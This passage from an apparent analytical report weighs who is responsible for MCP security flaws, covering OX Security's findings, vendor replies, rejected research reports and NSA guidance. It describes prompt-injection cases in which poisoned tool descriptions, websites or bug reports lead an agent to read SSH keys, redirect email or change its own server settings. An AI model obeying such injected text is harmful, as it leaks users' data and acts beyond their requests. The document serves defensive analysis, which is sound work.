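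OX Security's estimates of scale are less convincing. The 150 million downloads in its headline appear to be the sum of three figures in *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin: 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the SDK, so one installation can be counted twice. A program that contains the SDK is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command. The company found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, but its figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

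### Anthropic's reply and OX Security's answer

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a further reply from Anthropic that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local server connections, but did not change the code.

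The first reply is right about the mechanism. The security company Penligent points out that a client has to start a process to talk to a local server, and says the bug is in products that accept a raw command from outside. The second reply fits a code editor that asks the user before changing its settings, but not LangFlow, where a stranger could submit a command and nobody had a chance to refuse it.

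OX Security answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the danger. There is some evidence for this, as other researchers had separately reported the same mistake in five more products, including LibreChat and Anthropic's own MCP Inspector. The number of affected projects is also a reason to fix the problem in one place. OX Security counts over 200 open-source projects, and if 95% of 200 handled commands safely, ten would still be open to attack.

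The company proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined them all:

1. Programs would start only servers from a fixed list, which users choose by name.
2. The SDK would block risky programs, such as command shells, by default.
3. Developers who want to accept arbitrary commands would have to set a flag whose name warns of the danger.
4. Marketplaces would require a signed statement of what each server can access.

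Blocking risky programs in the SDK would probably fail as Flowise's filter did, because many servers need a package runner to start, and a package runner can run almost anything. The Flowise case counts as much against a filter in the SDK as against relying on developers, though flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a security tool, treats it as proof that developers can't do the job. A fixed list does close the gap, because nobody can submit a command, but it suits a web service better than a coding tool, whose users expect to connect any server they like.

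The warning flag is the easiest proposal to defend. A developer building a settings page would learn of the danger while writing the code, and reviewers could search for the flag. However, it blocks nothing once a developer has set it, as Windsurf would have had to. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team at OX Security, told TechTalks (*Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability*, 2026) that the protocol would remain useful after a redesign along these lines. Existing programs that accept commands from users would stop working until their developers set the flag, but this is a small drawback.

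OX Security sells security products and added detection of the pattern to them after this research. That gives it a reason to exaggerate the scale of the problem, but the commands it ran and the fixes that several developers released don't depend on its estimates.

### Did the user configure it?

The strongest form of the vendors' first premise is that only the user knows whether they want a particular server, so the host asks and the user decides, as with any program they install. Cursor told OX Security that the user has to accept the edit to the settings file. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) notes that most code editors ask before changing these settings.

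The premise is false in several of the cases above. In LangFlow, a stranger could configure the server, and in Windsurf, the agent configured it on a website's instructions. OX Security objects that even when a host asks users to approve the edit, they can agree without knowing what it contains. In its reply to Breen, Anthropic extended the premise by treating trust in a folder as covering servers that a stranger's branch added later.

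### Does the documentation settle it?

The MCP maintainers make the strongest case for treating configured servers as trusted. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says the SDK doesn't defend a client against a malicious local server, because the server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". An attacker who can already read every file gains nothing by exploiting a bug in the connection. The maintainers add that the connection is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs a server with reduced rights must enforce those limits themselves.

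This reasoning holds for an ordinary local server but not for a remote one. The hobbyist's weather server runs nothing on the programmer's laptop, so if its description gets the agent to read an SSH key, the hobbyist has gained access that connecting the server didn't provide. The reasoning also fails for a local server in a working sandbox, because the server's text can still lead the agent to use tools outside the sandbox.

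Documentation also can't make a server trustworthy. It helps by telling users that the product relies on the servers they connect, but they still have to find out which servers to trust. OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to 11 marketplaces, and nine published it without a security review, so a listing in most of them wasn't evidence that a server was trustworthy. GitHub rejected the entry, which shows that a marketplace can check submissions, and Cline didn't respond.

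### Is it a vulnerability?

The vendors' conclusion depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Maintainers generally reserve the word for cases where an attacker crossed a boundary the product was supposed to enforce, and with good reason. A command shell runs destructive commands when told to, and treating that as a flaw would make it harder for maintainers to find the reports they can act on.

Even when a maintainer classifies a report correctly, the hazard can still be worth reducing. An automated reviewer classed Tenable's report about Claude Code's GitHub component as a configuration issue, but Anthropic later reopened it and fixed the flaw. Upsonic added a warning without removing the feature.

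Some vendors had a better reason for declining. They told OX Security that the command runs in a sandbox and can't reach other customers' data. OX Security accepts this but replies that attackers could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise their traffic. Those harms are much smaller than access to other customers' data, which the sandbox prevents and a sentence in the documentation does not.

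### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli received similar answers when they reported problems with tool descriptions and related data. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Where the reply placed the duty |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK maintainers | Rug pulls | On the host, which should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | Outside its library |
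| LangChain | Tool arguments that skip the check against the input schema | On nobody, since the code works "as intended" |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema | On whoever connects the server, since AutoGen documents servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | On users, who should vet servers like any other outside service |

deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's reply concerned AutoGen, which is separate from the AG2 framework in the researchers' attack tests.

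The replies from LangChain, the SDK maintainers, Microsoft and deepset mostly agree that responsibility lies with those who build and run the finished application. Shaikh and Montaruli draw a slightly different conclusion from their evidence, that there is a "structural accountability vacuum" in which each layer points to the next and none takes ownership. They read LangChain's replies as leaving validation to model makers, but the passages they quote don't mention model makers, and LangChain told OX Security that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. The SDK maintainers named the host, while Microsoft and deepset pointed to the people who choose the servers.

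There is still a gap if those people don't do the work. Most of the applications that Huang and colleagues tested didn't check tool descriptions automatically. Model makers train their models to resist poisoned descriptions, but the results are very uneven, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model maker guarantees this resistance in a contract.

The MCP project also does some security work itself. According to Model Context Protocol, its Security Interest Group reviews new threats, maintains a shared threat model and works on requirements for proving a server's identity. Proof of identity would help against impostors, but not against a genuine server with a hostile description.

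### What a general-purpose library can check

LangChain argues that its library should pass on exactly what the server sent and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This argument is strong when the validation would involve judging what a description means. A library that serves both a bank and a hobby project can't know whether an instruction to copy every message to a certain address is company policy or theft. The weak results of Shaikh and Montaruli's own scanner somewhat support LangChain's position.

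"Any sort of validation" includes mechanical checks as well as judgments about meaning. If a tool's input schema requires a number and the model supplies a paragraph, software can reject the call without judging anyone's intentions. It can also store a hash of each tool's description and report any change, or refuse two tools with the same name, as Pydantic AI already does. A developer who uses a library would reasonably expect it to check inputs against the schema.

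The SDK maintainers' reply about rug pulls is also only partly convincing. They said the protection is the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". A dishonest server could indeed omit any notification that its tools had changed, but client-side software can compare the old and new definitions without the server's cooperation. Reviewing each call is a weak substitute if a person has to do it, because reviewers caught few of the dangerous commands in the study that Pipeline Mag quotes.

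### What the NSA asks

On 20 May, the US National Security Agency announced that its Artificial Intelligence Security Center had released guidance for organisations that adopt MCP (NSA, 2026). The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), doesn't bind private companies. It conflicts with the vendors' argument on one central point, because NSA advises builders to treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool comes from a source they have already vetted.

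Most of the work falls on those who build and deploy MCP systems. The NSA asks them to:

- choose maintained servers, and review the code under their strictest audit process if they have one;
- separate tools that handle public data from tools that handle sensitive data, and prefer a local server for private data;
- check every call's arguments against a schema, an expected range and the setting in which the tool will run;
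- run each tool in a sandbox, and deny it files and networks it doesn't need;
- send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses;
- sign sensitive messages, with an expiry time so that nobody can reuse them;
- log every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved;
- keep an inventory of servers and scan the network for any that nobody approved.

The NSA places some responsibility on the protocol's designers. It describes MCP as flexible and underspecified, and finds that the specification falls short on security and privacy. It says MCP leaves implementers to link sessions to identities, revoke tokens and define audit logs, among other things. It also quotes the admission in MCP's documentation that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Some of these criticisms are dated because the guidance predates the July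 2026 revision, which removed protocol sessions and tightened the authorization rules.

The recommendations also vary in what they can stop. A filter on outgoing traffic would prevent a compromised linter from sending SSH keys to an unlisted address. Signing messages guards against tampering in transit, but a hobbyist who rewrites the weather tool's description can sign the new one too. The NSA recommends scanning output for forbidden keywords and signs of prompt injection, but attackers can reword their text to get past such scans. The agency is also cautious about security proxies made for MCP, which it considers immature.

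A large company can follow most of this list, but a team of three that installs a bug-tracker server probably has no audit process, traffic filter or central log. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports OX Security's complaint that MCP puts "the entire burden of security" on developers who build on it. That overstates the case, since the protocol has binding rules on tokens, but it describes a small team's position fairly well.

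### Who can see the problem, and who can stop it?

It makes little sense to assign a duty to someone who can't detect the failure or can't do anything about it. The table compares the candidates on both counts.

| Party | What they, or their software, can see | What they can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Flaws that recur across products, but no actual sessions | Gaps in the rules; they can't make anyone comply |
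| SDK maintainers | Commands, definitions and messages that pass through the library, but usually not the user's request | Unsafe defaults, malformed messages and unnoticed changes to definitions |
| Host developer | The request, all tool definitions, every call and every result | Unapproved servers, forbidden calls and, with a sandbox, access to files and networks |
| Model maker | The text in the context, but often not whether it is true | Some injections, without a guarantee |
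| Server author | The server's code, the rights it requests and often who wrote the content | Excessive rights, and strangers' text that looks like the server's own |
| Deploying organisation | Its approved servers, its own addresses and its sensitive data | Unapproved servers, broad tokens and traffic to unknown addresses |
| User | What they meant to ask for, and whatever the host displays | Servers they don't need, and calls they can recognise as wrong |

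The host's developer bears the most responsibility, because the host's software handles every tool call and can refuse it. When the weather server's description contains an instruction to redirect email, the email server receives an ordinary request, and the SDK passes on a well-formed message. Only the host has what the user wrote, the weather tool's description and the changed recipient together. The same reasoning applies to LangFlow, which is also a host. Its developers decided who could reach the settings page, and they could have required a login regardless of what the SDK did.

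The others are still responsible where they have better information. Sentry can keep strangers' error reports apart from its own text, but a host can't reliably separate them afterwards. Only the programmer's employer knows whether a backup address belongs to the company, so the employer has to supply the list of permitted addresses for the host or a traffic filter to enforce.

Several parties can share responsibility for a failure, and none of them is excused by the others' mistakes. Suppose a stranger's bug report gets the agent to email a configuration file. The model followed instructions in the report, the host allowed email to an unknown recipient, and the team had connected a public tracker and an email server in one session. Any of the three could have prevented the leak. If the team needs both tools in one session, having the host restrict recipients is more reliable than counting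 on the model to resist, since the restriction doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

Vendors most often name users as the responsible party, although users have the least information. Users can decide whether to connect a bug tracker, and it is fair to hold them responsible for that decision if the host shows the server's full command and the rights it will have. But they can't inspect 69 packages or predict what next month's release will do. A programmer who works alone also has no administrator to restrict servers or filter traffic, and so gets those protections only if the host turns them on by default.
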